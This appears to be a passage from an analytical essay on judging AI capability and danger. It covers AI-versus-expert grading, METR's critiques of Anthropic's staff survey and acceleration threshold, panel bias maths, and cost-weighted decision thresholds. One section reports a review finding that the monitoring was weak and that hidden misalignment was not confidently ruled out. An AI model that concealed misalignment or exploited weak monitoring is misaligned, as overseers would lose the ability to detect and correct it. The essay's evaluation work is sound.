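For open-ended work, such as a legal brief or a research plan, the graders' opinions are the reference standard. Patwardhan and colleagues relied on professionals' preferences for GDPval. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can do the grading. Models chose one proposal from each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the researchers compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

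Even at 77% agreement, experts disagree on 23% of the pairs. If two equally good experts judge independently and agree 77% of the time, each picks the better proposal about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² = 0.77. But they may agree partly because they share tastes or have read the same papers, in which case 87% is too high.

The model's score of 60% is only about two standard errors (of 5 points each) above chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test that November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The newer models may be bad at judging research, but the test measures agreement with experts, so a model would also lose marks for noticing a flaw the experts had missed. Researchers can settle a disagreement between a model and the experts only by carrying out the proposals, as Si and colleagues did with an AI's research ideas.

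### Sixteen employees and a danger threshold

Some of the most important judgments about AI concern whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, at which its developer has promised to take further precautions. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its models had done too well on most of its tests of autonomous work for the results to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic also described the survey in the model's system card, its public account of the model's abilities and risks.

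METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this survey. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 45%.

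Five of the 16 didn't tick it at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One never directly answered the question. METR received only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic contacted only the people who gave alarming answers, so it could not catch mistakes in the reassuring ones.

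Suppose 20 employees are evenly split over whether the chance is above 50%, and two on each side tick the wrong box by accident. The first count is still 10 to 10. If the company contacts only the 10 who ticked "above", the two who did so by accident will switch, but the two who ticked "below" by accident won't be contacted, so the final count will be 12 to 8 for "below".

The survey's wording may also have lowered the answers. It began by telling staff that the survey was a main input into deciding whether the model had reached a particular safety level, and its key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. But METR doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, because its own trial had found that programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Employees who use a model every day may overrate it, while the survey's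 wording may lead them to underrate it. Sixteen answers in such broad categories can't show which effect was stronger.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field. If the five employees meant their first answers literally, they had probably overrated the model. The survey's result may have been right, but on its own it would have been poor evidence.

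### Is 1.97 less than 2?

By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a model now crosses it if AI progress is twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much to AI research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Someone must still decide when AI began to contribute much, even though this test looks more objective than a staff survey. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by about 14 afterwards. Doubling therefore means 12 points a year if the earlier period is the right baseline, and about 28 if the later one is.

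In its public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

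METR's later estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in its investigation, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed it. METR's headline finding of a twofold acceleration was what most of the staff on the assessment judged likely, not a direct measurement. METR also said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

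Judgments about danger can also depend on judgments about capability. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that this was true as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the reviewers had underrated the models, their main reason for thinking the risk was low would have been wrong.

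The review was also fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. After reading examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

The wording of such reports makes errors hard to find. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the claim that severe and widespread hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four others, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Nobody can calculate a Brier score from these words, or tell how strongly the four claims together support the conclusion. If each claim alone would reduce an even chance of such misalignment to 30%, and all four are independent, the combined odds are (3/7)⁴ = 0.034, or a chance of about 3%. If all four depend on the same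 assumption, the chance may still be close to 30%.

### Why a larger panel doesn't remove a shared bias

An obvious response to all this is to ask more experts. That works if their mistakes are independent, but not if they are all wrong in the same direction. Suppose judges underrate a system by b points on average, and their individual estimates are scattered around that average with a standard deviation of s. The average of n judges then has an error of b plus whatever scatter hasn't cancelled out, so

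expected squared error = b² + s²/n

With a shared bias of 10 points and a scatter of 20, the results are:

| Judges | Expected squared error | Typical error (its square root) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 + 400 = 500 | 22.4 points |
| 5 | 100 + 80 = 180 | 13.4 points |
| 25 | 100 + 16 = 116 | 10.8 points |
| 100 | 100 + 4 = 104 | 10.2 points |

Adding judges cannot bring the squared error below 100. Five judges with half the bias would have a squared error of 25 + 80 = 105, about the same as a hundred judges with the full bias. An organiser with a limited budget may therefore do better to give a few judges better information than to recruit more.

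A large panel can also be misleadingly precise. The average of 25 judges' scores has a standard error of 20/√25 = 4 points, so a report might give a 95% confidence interval of 8 points either side. The true score, 10 points above the average, would be outside that interval.

Experts can share a bias because they tried the same outdated model, read the same papers, or find the same tasks hard. A panel that mixes radiologists, statisticians and AI researchers might share fewer of these errors, but this isn't guaranteed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, profession made little difference to forecasts.

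### Blind grading, early predictions and better access

Hiding whether a person or an AI did the work is easy, and the experiments in which doctors rated identical advice under different labels suggest that it can remove a small bias. It can't do much more. Graders may still recognise an AI's style, and hiding the source doesn't help them notice flaws in a research plan. Evaluators also can't hide the source when the question is whether a particular model is dangerous.

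Asking experts for a number before they see the results creates a record that nobody can revise later, though it doesn't make their first estimate more accurate. METR could show how far programmers had overestimated the benefit of AI because it had asked them for forecasts before they began. If it had only asked them afterwards whether they were surprised, it would have learned much less. The question should specify the model, its tools and the set of cases. It should also accept any percentage, as METR recommended for Anthropic's survey. METR also recommended more respondents, neutral wording and a description of how much each person had used the model.

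Experts should also judge the current system, which is difficult for outsiders when companies have stronger unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of Anthropic's public models fit a steady rate of progress with one jump, but that this explanation fails once the internal models are included. He also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. With internal data and about 15 interviews, METR's evaluators estimated a factor of about 2. This is one case, but it suggests that inside access can correct the estimates of even AI researchers who study the subject full-time.

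Evaluators' access helps everyone else only if they can publish what they found. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants evaluators to share as much evidence as possible so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators' work. She works for an evaluator, but her proposal would expose evaluators to more criticism. The redactions in METR's Anthropic report show how difficult the proposal will be to carry out.

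Judgments also need an expiry date. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s. It suggests agreeing in advance on observable events that would trigger a new assessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own.

### Scoring and weighting the judges

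An organiser who has a record of past estimates can give more weight to the better judges. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this, which analysts have used for risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Each expert first estimates several test quantities whose true values the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate, a low value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

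The method rewards experts for being calibrated and for giving narrow ranges. Calibration matters more, so an expert can't earn a high weight with narrow ranges that miss the truth too often. For example, a well-calibrated expert has only about a 1 in 16,000 chance of seeing the truth exceed her high value on five or more of ten independent questions, so an expert with that result will get little or no weight.

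Good test questions are hard to find for AI. RAND's report says the field has few forecasts with known outcomes. The questions are also rarely independent, because one surprising advance can make the same expert wrong on all ten. So they should come from several years and cover different kinds of tasks, including some where AI did worse than expected.

A good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risk of catastrophe. Weighting forecasters by past accuracy can improve a forecast of next year's test score, but it is little help in deciding whose opinion of a distant danger to trust. It also can't remove a bias that every forecaster shares.

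### Starting from the trend

An organiser can start with a trend line and ask experts to justify any departure from it, instead of asking them for a forecast from scratch. In the same tournament, even the pooled forecasts did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. The organiser should record the trend forecast, the experts' adjustments and their reasons, so that after a few rounds it is clear whether the adjustments help. Meehl's clinicians needed the same test when they wanted to override a formula.

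A trend line is only as reliable as its data and scale, as the widely different extrapolations for FrontierMath show. Even METR's popular time-horizon trend may have a weakness in its data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a collection METR draws on, have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. METR used only some of HCAST's tasks, and it is unclear how many of those have public solutions. If models memorised a constant share of the answers, the trend would start too high but might still have the right slope. If newer models memorised more, the slope would also be too steep. RAND's report recommends tests that outsiders can't see and benchmarks that add new questions every month.

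Experts may accept a default forecast more readily if they can change it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20, 73% did.

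People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by less than 5 on average. They also predicted more accurately than the group with the all-or-nothing choice, because more of them relied on the model. In another experiment, the size of the permitted change did not affect how many people chose to use the model. An organiser could therefore let a panel move the trend forecast by up to, say, 10 points without explanation, and require a written argument for anything larger. A strict limit would be risky because it would also stop an expert from correcting for something the trend misses, such as an error in the test.

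The participants were mostly young people in a university laboratory, so we don't know whether radiologists would react the same way. In the first three of the four experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences in how accurate people thought the model was. In the fourth, people who could adjust the model were more likely to think it performed better than they did. Being able to adjust a model does reliably get people to use it, but it may not correct their low opinion of the model.

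Other remedies have had modest effects. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, there is about a 56% chance that a random person who received one of these interventions would be more favourable to the algorithm than a random person who didn't. Changing the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, which raises that chance to about 65%.

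These experiments tried to make people more willing to use algorithms, which isn't the same as making their estimates more accurate. Capogrosso and colleagues consider it promising to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful. On an evaluation panel, that could replace automation neglect with automation bias. The organiser should instead tell judges how often the system was right on cases like the ones they are about to see.

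### Adding ten points to every estimate

If experts usually underrate AI, it is tempting just to raise all their estimates. When the bias is known, this works very well. If 25 judges are 10 points too low on average and the organiser adds 10, their expected squared error falls from 116 to 16. In general, adding c points changes it to

(b − c)² + s²/n

which is an improvement only if c is less than twice the true bias. If the judges are really only 4 points too low, adding 10 leaves them 6 points too high, and the squared error rises from 32 to 52. If they were already 5 points too high, it rises from 41 to 241.

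Experts overestimate AI's usefulness often enough to matter. Virologists overestimated how well novices with AI help would do in the laboratory, and the programmers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI would speed up their work. An upward correction that suits tests with checkable answers could make forecasts about finished work worse.

A panel's own record on similar questions is the best guide to the size of the correction, but it is still uncertain. If a panel was 10 points too low on average over nine past questions, and its errors had a standard deviation of 15, the average has a standard error of 15/√9 = 5, so the panel's usual bias could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 20 points. An organiser would then be wise to add somewhat less than 10, especially if the nine questions came from the same period of rapid progress. Experts may also start to correct themselves once they hear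 that they tend to underrate AI, and a second correction would then overshoot.

### When one error costs more than the other

For safety, it may be much worse to underrate a model than to overrate it. If a developer underrates a dangerous model, people may be hurt. If it overrates a harmless one, it wastes money on safeguards and delays useful work. Say that missing a danger is k times as bad as a false alarm, and that p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Adding safeguards is worthwhile when

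p × k > (1 − p) × 1

which means whenever p is greater than 1/(k + 1). With equal costs that is 50%, but if a missed danger is 19 times as bad, it is only 5%.

This is why the lowest box in Anthropic's survey, "<50%", was so uninformative. All 16 employees could have ticked it even if they thought there was a 30% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. For someone who should act at 5%, a 30% estimate would have been a clear warning.

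The same reasoning justifies moving the threshold on a test. Suppose a model is dangerous if its true score is above 80, and the errors in a panel's estimates of that score follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| A missed danger is | Act if the chance of danger exceeds | Act if the panel's estimate exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| as bad as a false alarm | 50% | 80 |
| 4 times as bad | 20% | 72 |
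| 19 times as bad | 5% | 64 |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | 57 |

For a hospital that wants an AI to read scans without a radiologist, however, overrating the AI may be the worse mistake. If trusting a bad system is four times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the hospital should wait until it is at least 80% sure that the system is good enough. Raising all expert ratings by the same amount would make the developer more careful and the hospital less careful.

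It is therefore better to keep the estimate as accurate as possible and let each user choose a threshold. Anthropic did something like this when it began to act as though its models could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons, as Webull, a stock-trading site, reports. But it also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", while saying that its arguments would probably still support "very low". Readers of the new rating can't tell how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from caution.

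Mixing the two can lead people to count the same caution twice. Suppose a panel has no bias but adds 10 points to its estimates to be safe. A regulator who thinks a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm acts when the panel's estimate reaches 64. In effect, the regulator is acting on an honest estimate of 54, which would be right only if a missed danger were about 240 times as bad as a false alarm.
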